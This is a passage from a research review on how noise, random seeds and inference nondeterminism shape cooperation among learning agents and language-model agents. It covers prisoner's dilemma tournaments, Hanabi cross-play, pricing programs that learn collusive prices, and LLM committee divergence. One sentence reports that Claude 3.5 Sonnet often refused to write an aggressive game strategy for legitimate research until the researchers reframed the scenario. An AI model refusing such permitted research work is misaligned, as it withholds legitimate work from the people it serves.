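| Strategy | Pair, no errors | Pair, 1% errors | Pair, 10% errors | Against a permanent defector, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
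| Generous tit-for-tat (one third) | 3 | 2.97 | 2.74 | 0.67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 2.95 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.98 | 2.81 | 1 |

Contrition looks best in the table, but the table doesn't cover populations that mix different strategies. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the three repairs in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, simulations and theory. They found that generosity was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and that contrition was even more effective when they had.

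A population won't necessarily find a strategy that copes well with errors, even when one exists. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied a version of the game in which players move in turn. They took every strategy that a machine with one or two internal states can carry out, calculated the payoffs for each pairing under noise, and let selection act on the mix. The populations ended in one of a few regimes. In two of them, everyone played either permanent defection or GRIM, which never forgives a defection. The third was a cooperative alliance in which the most common strategy, Forgiver, answers a defection with one defection and then tries to cooperate again. Populations were much less likely to reach the cooperative regime at higher error rates.

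### Strategies written by language models

Theorists chose the strategies in all of these models. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had language models write them. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe, in words, an aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. ChatGPT-4o then turned each description into a Python program. People can inspect the programs before using them. The method also avoids a weakness of models that choose each move separately, which may miss even simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves.

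Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude under each of three prompts. The default prompt explained the game directly. The refine prompt also asked the model to criticize and rewrite its strategy, and the prose prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. In the noisy matches, each player's action had a 10 percent chance of flipping in every round.

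Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies opened with cooperation and then played something close to tit-for-tat, but errors lowered their payoffs by very different amounts. With the default prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 a round against each other without noise and 2.07 with it, which is less than plain tit-for-tat earns under noise. ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies fell only from 3.00 to 2.62, about what win-stay, lose-shift earns, and its prose strategies earned 2.74 under noise, as much as generous tit-for-tat. These are averages over 25 different programs, so similar payoffs don't imply similar rules, but some of the programs could evidently return to cooperation after an error.

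Willis and colleagues used a Moran process to find out which attitude wins under competition. This is a model of a finite population in which one member at a time is replaced by a copy of another. Twelve agents play one another, and each draws a random strategy of its assigned attitude for every match. The program then picks one agent with probability proportional to its total payoff and copies its attitude to another agent picked at random. This repeats until all twelve have the same attitude, which is called fixation. If attitude did not affect payoffs, each of the twelve agents would be equally likely to spread its attitude to all the others, so an attitude that starts with eight agents would reach fixation in 67 percent of runs. This figure is the benchmark for judging whether aggression has an advantage.

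With ChatGPT-4o's default strategies and no noise, a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents starts almost exactly on the border between two basins of attraction. An aggressive agent's average payoffs against the other eleven add up to 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.37, and a cooperative agent's add up to 8 × 1.55 + 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.38. From this start, 66 percent of the runs ended with twelve aggressive agents. From a balanced start, with four agents of each kind, the sums are 22.83 for an aggressive agent and 27.16 for a cooperative one, and only 14 percent of the runs ended in aggression.

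Noise raised the share of aggressive endings in most conditions. With ChatGPT-4o's prose strategies and an aggressive majority, the share rose from 35 to 60 percent. With the default strategies it fell from 66 to 59 percent, but each figure comes from 100 runs, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7 points.

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression. Without noise, a player who breaks a run of mutual cooperation must be trying to exploit the other. With noise, it may have been an accident, so there is less reason to retaliate. The payoffs for the prose prompt fit this explanation. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.29 against cooperative ones without noise and 2.53 with it. With the default prompt, the aggressive strategies gained little, rising from 2.09 to 2.17, while cooperative strategies lost more, 0.38 a round, in matches with each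 other. Noise seems to have helped aggression in that case mainly by disrupting cooperation, as it does between tit-for-tat players.

### Eight newer models

In May, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and increased the runs to 500 per condition. Each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so differences between companies could reflect programming skill as well as strategy. An August follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), tested four models from Chinese companies and removed this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for all of them.

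The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive. The first figure is for runs without noise and the second is for runs with 10 percent noise.

| Model | Default prompt | Prose prompt | Refine prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 60 | 32 → 64 | 59 → 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 → 61 | 65 → 77 | 56 → 73 |
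| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 → 63 | 60 → 70 | 62 → 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22 → 52 | 46 → 66 | 28 → 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37 → 75 | 48 → 72 | 44 → 74 |
| Qwen3-Max | 19 → 77 | 36 → 67 | 43 → 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17 → 59 | 57 → 63 | 38 → 55 |
| GLM-5.1 | 45 → 72 | 70 → 80 | 55 → 66 |

With noise, the share of aggressive endings rose in all 24 combinations, by between 3 and 58 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's default strategies without noise, a cooperative agent at the start of a run earned about two thirds more than an aggressive one. The aggressive majority usually lost in those runs, but it usually won when there was noise.

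Noise barely changed the results for some combinations. Claude's refine strategies went from 59 to 62 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 62 to 66 percent, changes too small to distinguish from chance even with 500 runs each. Rewriting had already made the aggressive strategies almost as profitable as the cooperative ones, so aggressive agents were winning nearly as often as their starting numbers would predict. Noise had little cooperative advantage left to remove, so these small changes are not necessarily a reassuring sign of robustness.

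A large increase in aggressive endings shows an advantage for aggression only if their share ends above the 67 percent benchmark. In the May study, three of the twelve combinations exceeded it under noise: Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose and refine prompts and, narrowly, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the prose prompt. In the other nine, noise reduced or removed cooperation's advantage without giving aggression one. Noise also gave aggression an advantage with some of the Chinese models. From a balanced start, where the benchmark is 33 percent, aggressive endings rose from 1 to 44 percent with Qwen3-Max's default strategies and from 9 to 42 percent with DeepSeek V4 Pro's. In both cases aggression became the most common ending.

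### What 500 runs settled, and what they did not

In an early version of the May results, based on 100 runs from a balanced start, noise seemed to make cooperative endings more common for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the default prompt. In 500 runs, noise made them less common, reducing them from 42 to 35 percent, and Zúñiga Bolívar attributed the earlier result to sampling noise. The standard error of the difference between two such percentages, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is about 7 points with 100 runs each and about 3 points with 500. A hundred runs would have been enough to detect Claude's 48-point rise, but not to show reliably the direction of a change as small as Gemini's.

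Comparisons with older results have the same limitation. Averaged over the three prompts, noise reduced cooperative endings by 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original experiment. The older figure comes from only 100 runs per condition, and Zúñiga Bolívar found that the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant, so it does not establish progress between generations.

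More runs don't reduce uncertainty about the strategies themselves. Each model wrote one library of 75 strategies per prompt for the noiseless games, and all 500 runs of a condition drew on the same library. Another 75 strategies from the same model might give different results. A correction to the May paper gives some idea of the risk. Two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's libraries had been cut short, to 21 and 7 strategies. With complete libraries, the most common ending for its refine prompt changed from neutral to cooperative.

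In the August study, Zúñiga Bolívar tested a smaller change by having a different model rewrite the code of 8 of the 75 strategies in each library, then repeating the noiseless runs from a balanced start. The result about aggression held, with the share of aggressive endings moving by at most 4 percentage points. The most common ending changed in 5 of the 12 combinations, always between cooperative and neutral, which had been nearly tied and whose strategies behave much alike. These changes raised the number of combinations in which the cooperative ending was most common from six to nine.

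The models wrote separate "noise-aware" strategies for the noisy games, so Claude's rise from 12 percent in the quiet games to 60 percent in the noisy ones combines the effects of the flipped actions and the different strategies. Running the original strategies with noise would separate the two effects.

Ten percent is also a lot of noise. At least one of the two players' actions flips in 19 percent of rounds, or about 190 rounds per match. The experiments compared this error rate only with zero, so they cannot show whether aggression increases at an error rate of one in a thousand or only when mistakes are common. The tit-for-tat calculation shows that a tiny error rate can matter in a long game, but it might barely affect a population of more forgiving programs.

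The experimenters also assigned the agents' attitudes. In a run that started with eight aggressive agents, the agents were aggressive because a prompt had asked for aggressive strategies, so these percentages don't measure how likely a model is to turn aggressive unprompted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for one prose scenario about academics who could share or hide their findings, until Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

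Strategies labelled "aggressive" can earn very different payoffs. Without noise, two of Qwen3-Max's default aggressive strategies earn 1.00 a round against each other, the payoff of constant mutual defection. Two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's refined aggressive strategies earn 2.43, more than a tit-for-tat pair earns with errors. Outcomes also depend on group size. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that, in three other games, strategies written under selfish prompts came to dominate when agents played in groups of 64, and total payoffs fell to between 4 and 23 percent of the possible range.

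## How random seeds in training lead to different learned behaviour

The strategies in the previous section stayed fixed throughout each match. When programs instead learn by playing one another, chance also affects what they learn. The starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are random, and an agent explores by sometimes trying a random action to find out what happens. Chance also determines which situations the agent meets and in what order, for example through the shuffle of a deck of cards.

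A single learner can often overcome the effects of its random seed. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) note in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* that simple value-learning methods reach an optimal solution if the agent explores enough and its learning rate shrinks over time. This guarantee doesn't hold for several agents learning together, because each agent's best action depends on what the others are doing, which changes as they learn.

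Suppose Ann and Ben score a point whenever they press the same button, red or blue. At first Ann presses red 52 percent of the time and Ben 49 percent. Each shifts toward the button that currently pays better, at a speed proportional to the difference in payoff. Ann drifts toward blue, and Ben drifts toward red twice as fast, because her 52 percent is twice as far from 50 as his 49 percent. They meet just above 50 percent red, and from there each gives the other more reason to press red, until both press only red. If Ben had started at 47 percent, both would have ended on blue. They end on red if their starting percentages for red add up to more than 100, and on blue if the total is less.

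Both runs end with a perfect score, so the scores don't show that the pairs learned opposite conventions. But if Ann from the first run plays with Ben from the second, they never score.

### Cross-play in Hanabi

This problem became well known through Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They infer their own cards from a limited number of hints and from what their partners do. A perfect game scores 25. Developers usually train Hanabi agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, so a hint can come to mean whatever the copies happen to settle on.

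Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with one self-play method, using four slightly different network designs and three seeds for each, then paired every agent with every other. The scores form a *cross-play matrix*, a grid with a row for each first player and a column for each second player. Scores averaged 23.97 points in the 12 diagonal cells, where each agent plays with itself, and 2.52 in the other 132 cells.

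The 12 training runs learned different codes. One agent hinted a particular color to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another agent took that hint as an instruction to play the second card. A tester who compared only the final scores would have concluded that the runs had all learned much the same thing, because the standard error on the diagonal was only 0.04.

These agents differed in network design as well as seed. Hu and colleagues also mention an agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, but they had picked that agent for its good cross-play. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) later separated the two causes in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. They trained four or five agents per setting that differed only in seed, and varied a bonus that rewards an agent during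 training for keeping its choices random.

| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, larger bonus | Cross-play, larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the small bonus, a different seed was enough to ruin cooperation among four players. The larger bonus nearly closed the gap. In the two-player game, the larger bonus changed the self-play score by only 0.03 points but the cross-play score by 9 points, so a developer who tuned the agents on self-play alone would have had no reason to choose it.

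A three-action game from the same work shows why the bonus helps. Two players earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if they choose one of each. If either chooses the third, they earn 1. Ordinary self-play leads some seeds to the first action and others to the second, so pairs of agents from different seeds average 0. A large enough bonus stops the players from committing to either, and agents from every seed learn to rank the safe third action highest. Forkel and colleagues proved that a large enough bonus leads to the same strategy from any starting point, but only for idealized learning without sampling noise. They withdrew a version of the theorem that covered noisy learning after finding a mistake in the proof. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents no longer learned to play well.

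Hu and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, Other-Play. The rules of Hanabi treat all five colors alike, so the training program shuffles the color names separately for each player, which makes a code tied to a particular color useless. This raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 with an extra training task. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent. But the method did not remove every private code. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in the three-player game, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with their training partners and 17.36 in teams of agents from three separate training runs.

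Separate companies would also write their own versions of an algorithm, so varying only the seed may understate the differences between their agents. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with 11 versions of Other-Play and eight seeds of each. In the game Yokai, agents from different seeds of one version averaged 4.89 points together, compared with 4.85 for agents from different versions. Varying the seed was therefore a good substitute for varying the code here. The test covers one game and one algorithm, and it leaves out 11 other versions whose agents played poorly even with themselves.

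### When noise in learning changes the regime

In Hanabi, agents learned a successful convention with every seed, and problems arose only when agents with different conventions played together. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, some pairs of learners can end up cooperating and others defecting. Barfuss and Meylahn studied how noise in learning affects the share of each outcome.

In one of the games studied, mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and the other player −0.2. Each agent remembers only the last round. For each of that round's four possible outcomes, the agent keeps estimates of the long-run value of cooperating and of defecting. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate and sometimes explores. After acting, it moves its estimate for that action part of the way toward the reward plus the discounted value of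 what comes next. The learning rate sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor sets how much the future counts.

Three pairs of strategies can be stable under this kind of learning: permanent defection, a form of GRIM, and win-stay, lose-shift. Exploration soon breaks cooperation between two GRIM players, so only win-stay, lose-shift supports lasting cooperation. Against that strategy, defecting once gains 0.5 immediately but leads to mutual defection in the next round, which loses 1. Without exploration, cooperation is stable if the discount factor is above 0.5. Exploring 10 percent of the time raises the threshold to about 0.6. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from earlier sections, the gain and the loss would both be 2, and no discount factor below 1 would make this pair stable, so the results that follow depend on the payoffs.

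Agents may not learn a strategy even if it is stable, so Barfuss and Meylahn next measured the basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each strategy. They used the deterministic limit of learning, in which each update uses the exact average over all possible outcomes, as if the agents had played infinitely many rounds between updates. Only the starting estimates were therefore random. At best, 40 to 50 percent of random starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift, and this required a learning rate and an exploration rate below about 0.1.

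They then restored the noise. The agents played 2,048 or 4,096 rounds with fixed strategies, updated their estimates from those rounds, and repeated. A finite sample gives a slightly wrong average, so each update was partly random. The share of 1,000 runs that reached win-stay, lose-shift rose above 80 percent, about twice the best deterministic result. These runs used a learning rate of 0.3. At that rate, more than half of the starting points in the deterministic version lead to permanent defection.

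The shares of permanent defection and GRIM rose and then fell, while the share of win-stay, lose-shift kept rising. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that noisy updates dislodge agents from the first two strategies more easily than from the third, though they have no formal theory of this. This resembles stochastic stability in the stag hunt, where the population ends up in the regime that is hardest to leave. Here, however, the noise is in the learning and makes the regime with the higher payoffs more likely.

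More noise did not always lead to more cooperation, which was low when the agents explored 30 percent of the time. The outcome also depended on when training stopped. High cooperation took on the order of 100,000 rounds when the agents learned in batches and a million when they updated after every round. Barfuss and Meylahn think an influential earlier experiment may have found little cooperation partly because its training runs were too short.

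Randomness in the environment can also affect what agents learn. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, trained pairs of agents to hunt a stag on a five-by-five grid, with five seeds in each of eight variants. Catching the stag together earned each agent 25, a plant earned 2, and meeting the stag alone lost an agent 1. When the stag moved toward the nearest agent, the pairs learned to hunt together at least part of the time. When it moved at random, they settled on plants in three of four variants. With these rewards, hunting is worthwhile if the partner hunts more than 12 percent of the time, so the risk of meeting the stag alone hardly explains why pairs settled on plants. A more likely reason is that two untrained agents rarely corner a wandering stag together, so they seldom receive the reward for catching it.

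### A thousand pairs of pricing programs

Cooperation between programs is unwelcome when they set prices for competing firms. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simulated firms set prices repeatedly using Q-learning, a method close to the one just described. Over many training sessions, the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for one period, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as a punishment that deters undercutting. They reported the same finding with unequal firms, different numbers of firms and several kinds of uncertainty.

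The finding of high prices has replicated well. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of pricing algorithms with different seeds. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.18. A forced undercut produced the familiar drop and recovery in prices in nearly all pairs.

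Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then stopped all learning and matched programs from different training runs, as in a Hanabi cross-play test. The average fell to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had earlier re-matched programs that could still learn, and the gain in profit fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent before the new partners partly recovered it. The clash of conventions harmed the players in Hanabi, but here it helps the programs' customers. A regulator who tested only programs that had trained together would therefore overestimate the prices they charge when first matched with programs from other training runs.

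Researchers disagree about whether the programs really punish each other. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every possible starting point led to one pattern of prices, so the pair would have returned to it after any disturbance. A forced price increase, which no cartel would want to punish, set off the same kind of price war in 960 pairs. Although a one-period undercut usually lost money, a program that calculated its best response to its partner's fixed strategy would have raised its profit by 17.5 percent on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices last because the programs never try the deviations that would be profitable.

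*Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites work by Abada and Lambin that attributes the apparent collusion to imperfect exploration. If they are right, high prices may depend on how the programs explore. A review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), reports that Q-learning programs that explore enough do not collude, and that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely to set prices. By contrast, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) presents more advanced algorithms that learn collusive prices much faster than Q-learning, and whose strategies are best responses to each other. But they do so in only some runs. The thousand pairs thus give a good estimate for one learning method in one simulated market, but it is unclear how far that estimate applies to the programs that firms use.

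### Moving crowds in a public goods game

*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, October 2026) reports how larger groups of learners behave across seeds. The simulation places 640 agents on a ring of 64 patches. The 448 cooperators produce a resource, and the 192 defectors only consume it. Crowding lowers everyone's payoff. The agents cannot change type, but each learns whether to stay, move left or move right.

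When cooperators learned faster than defectors, they sometimes formed bands that traveled around the ring. With the defectors' learning rate at 0.05, raising the cooperators' rate from 0.079 to 0.126 increased the number of seeds with traveling bands from 0 to 19 out of 20. Nothing in the environment favors left or right, yet 96 percent of cooperators in the traveling runs preferred the direction their band moved in. This shared direction is a convention, like Ann and Ben's choice of button, and it can change during training. In one condition that Zhang and Zhao trained for longer, the bands reversed direction once in each of five seeds, so the direction a tester saw would depend on when training stopped.

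The loss to the group was more consistent. Total payoff was 2,199 when all agents moved at random and averaged 1,977 when both types learned at the same rate. It was lower in all ten seeds, and the standard deviation of the loss was 94. When Zhang and Zhao replaced randomly moving defectors with trained ones and kept the same trained cooperators, the average payoff fell by 45. But it fell in only seven of ten seeds, and the 95 percent interval ran from a loss of 96 to a gain of 4. Zhang and Zhao report how many seeds showed each loss, so readers can see that the second is less certain.

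### Most frontier models come from one training run

Researchers use far fewer seeds when agents take more computation to train. The pricing study used 1,024. Forkel and colleagues mostly used four per setting, because each two-player Hanabi agent took more than 40 hours to train on a graphics processor. Developers usually train a frontier language model only once and release the result, because a second full run would cost about as much as the first. Almost no one retrains a frontier model with several seeds to compare how the resulting agents treat one another. Researchers can repeat the training of small models, or only the cheaper final stages of a large model's training, but neither captures any effect of chance on the rest of the large model's training.

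A test in which copies of one released model interact fills one diagonal cell of the cross-play matrix. If the developer later runs a retrained version alongside the old one, or another company's agents join in, the new pairings are off the diagonal, and the earlier test doesn't cover them.

Some evidence about such meetings is encouraging. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that play cooperative games with unknown partners. Each model wrote six programs in separate sessions, from differently worded prompts. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, agents trained by ordinary self-play had scored 195 with copies of themselves and 40 with agents from other seeds. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 213 with copies of themselves and 211 with one another. Programs by different companies' models also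 worked well together, and the best results came from pairing GPT-6 Astra's programs with Claude Fable 5.1's.

The six programs came from the same trained model, so they show how much its sessions vary, not how much a retrained model would differ. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge shared from training may help the programs coordinate. When the researchers changed the instructions to ask for the highest possible self-play score, the programs did worse with partners from other sessions than with themselves, and this gap was larger for more capable models.

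## How tiny differences grow among language-model agents

A language model's weights stay fixed after release, so two copies start out identical, but their behavior can still diverge. In a group of agents, a difference too small to notice can change what the whole group does. First, a rounding error or a random draw changes one *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step. Other agents read that token in a transcript or memory and write something different in response, and one of them may eventually change a vote or an action. The difference can also disappear at any point.

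### From a rounding error to a different word

A language model calculates a score for every token it could write next and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities or, at temperature zero, takes the most probable one. The model uses the text so far, including the new token, to calculate the next scores, so one changed token can alter everything after it.

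The scores are sums of many numbers, and the computer rounds as it adds, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, if it keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that the order of additions varies mainly because other people are using the same server. The server handles requests together in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, so the same prompt can get different rounding when the server is busier. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor,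 it got exactly the same result every time.

The lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26. vLLM's documentation and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describe similar modes now available in those two programs for running models.

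*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares answers at temperature zero across 12 configurations and reports that the answers can change with the number and type of graphics processors, and with the batch size. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives an early difference more time to grow.

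A fixed seed does not solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draws, while rounding affects the probabilities used with them. Suppose the first of two tokens has a probability of 0.503 and the seed produces a draw of 0.502, which selects that token. If different rounding lowers the probability to 0.501, the same draw selects the other token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this variation in probability is negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

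Companies that host models make few promises about repeatability. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs with a fixed seed as "(mostly) deterministic". Each response includes a code that changes when OpenAI reconfigures its servers, which OpenAI says may happen a few times a year, but answers can differ even when the code is the same. Microsoft says longer answers are generally less repeatable. Testers can no longer set the temperature to zero on some models. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. Griptape's *anthropic_utils*, part of a software library, applies the same rule to all later Opus models and to Sonnet models from version 5.0. For now, testers who need exact repetition generally have to run a model themselves.

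### Committees that read a reworded question

If rerunning an unchanged experiment always gives the same transcript, any difference between two runs must come from something the experimenter changed. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) used this to test whether committees of language models reduce or enlarge small differences.

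In the experiments, five agents discuss a policy question for 20 rounds and choose one of three options. There are 12 scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In every round, each agent receives the scenario, a table of the committee's current positions and a window of earlier arguments, normally 15. The agent replies with an argument and three numbers that show how strongly it prefers each option.

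Averaging these numbers over the five agents gives the committee's position in that round. If one committee is at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another is at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. Two committees that unanimously back different options are 1.41 apart. The researchers calculated the average distance *D*(*t*) over all pairs of runs in each round *t* and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of *D*(*t*) over rounds 3 to 20. A positive slope means the runs are moving apart.

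They modeled this slope on the *Lyapunov exponent*. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) defines this exponent for two histories that start at almost the same point. If the gap between them grows in proportion to *e* raised to the power λ*t*, then λ is the exponent. A positive exponent is a defining sign of chaos, in which even the smallest difference grows exponentially. In the fishing example, where distances from 80 tons double each month, λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per month. Jaca and colleagues found that inside a single reasoning model, the gap grows in occasional jumps and stays within limits, so one slope can describe it only roughly.

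For the repeatable committees, Shimao and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on one graphics processor at temperature zero. Exact reruns were identical. The researchers prepared 20 versions of each scenario with the same facts and options: the original, ten rephrasings and nine that changed only the formatting. Committees that read different versions moved apart in nearly all scenarios, whether or not the agents had assigned roles, and they often reached different decisions. The decision was most fragile in four scenarios, one each on health, income, speech and climate. In the health scenario, formatting changes alone separated the committees.

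Shimao and colleagues also ran committees on hosted models, mostly GPT-4.1 mini, at temperature zero and without changing the prompt, and these runs still moved apart. The table shows the results for one health scenario, with about 20 runs per row. The mixed committees combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The roles were a chair and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security.

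| Committee | Slope per round | Growth in distance, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles made the single-model committee less stable but the mixed committee more stable. The chair, whose job was to pull the discussion together, contributed more to the instability than any other role.

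Shimao and colleagues call their slope an operational index and say that it does not prove chaos in the mathematical sense. The lake, for example, has a positive exponent near 80 tons but is not chaotic. The slope can also be positive without any amplification. If every round gives each committee a fresh random push and nothing enlarges the earlier ones, the distance between two committees grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and the slope fitted over rounds 3 to 20 is 0.051. Hosted models do add fresh noise in every round, and only the mixed committee without roles moved apart much faster than that slope. Shimao and colleagues treat the hosted runs as weaker evidence of amplification than the repeatable ones.

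The repeatable committees had no fresh noise, but their agents reread the reworded scenario in each of the 20 rounds, so the change acted on them throughout the discussion, not only at the start. There is better evidence that discussion enlarges differences from a comparison in which the agents judged each scenario once, on their own. Rewording often changed these solo decisions less than it changed the committees' decisions, especially in the fragile health, income and climate scenarios, though not in every setting.

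### When two words nearly tie

In the committee experiments, many words differed between runs, so it was hard to tell which ones mattered. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, therefore changed the model's calculation at one token and tracked the effects. Their committee again had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and 20 rounds, and chose among three designs for universal health coverage.

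They first replayed a recorded run and checked that the replay matched it token by token. Then, at a chosen token, they changed the numbers inside one of the model's last layers and let the model continue at temperature zero. The changes ranged from a thousandth of the size of those numbers to their full size. A trial counted as a branch if any of the next ten tokens differed from the recording.

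A token's margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the top two scores are 20.00 and 19.99, a nudge that lowers the first by 0.02 changes the choice. If the second score is 15, the same nudge has no immediate effect on the choice. Nudges at low-margin tokens caused a branch in 604 of 5,120 trials, or 12 percent, while nudges at high-margin tokens caused none in 2,560. Without the two largest nudge sizes, the counts were 142 of 3,840 at low-margin tokens and 0 of 1,920 at high-margin tokens.

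The direction of the nudge mattered. At the same tokens, nudges calculated to shrink the margin caused a branch 43 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for nudges of the same size calculated to widen it. The contrast between low and high margins also held in five other policy scenarios, with a smaller model, and when the researchers left out punctuation and other tokens that carry little content.

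Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then ran the committee to the end from 15 of the low-margin branches. The text remained different in all 15. The agents' preferences and the final decision stayed the same in 11 of them. Three of the other four ended with a different final decision, and the fourth changed only the agents' preferences. Some branches that began with a nudge in a random direction also diverged, so the effect depended on the changed text rather than the kind of nudge that produced it. In the comparison runs where a nudge changed no token, the committee typically continued exactly as before.

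Whether a branch faded depended on what the other agents did with the new words. The agents could ignore or correct them, or the words could be filler. But an altered sentence could also give another agent a premise for its argument, or change the preference numbers that the software copied into the shared record.

Three of the 15 decisions changed, so one token can redirect a committee, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers chose which branches to continue, and their nudges did not imitate the rounding errors of real hardware. The 5,120 trials also came from only five agent turns, so they provide far fewer independent observations. The experiment did not include a single agent writing alone, so it cannot show that committees are more sensitive than single agents.

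When two tokens are nearly tied, far smaller changes can alter which one ranks first. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, adjusted a model's input for the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two next tokens were almost equal. They then shifted the input by up to a hundred-millionth in two directions and recorded the top token at each point of a fine grid. Neighboring points had different top tokens about 16 percent of the time, and the two tokens formed a speckled pattern with no smooth border between them.

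### One agent that argues for defection

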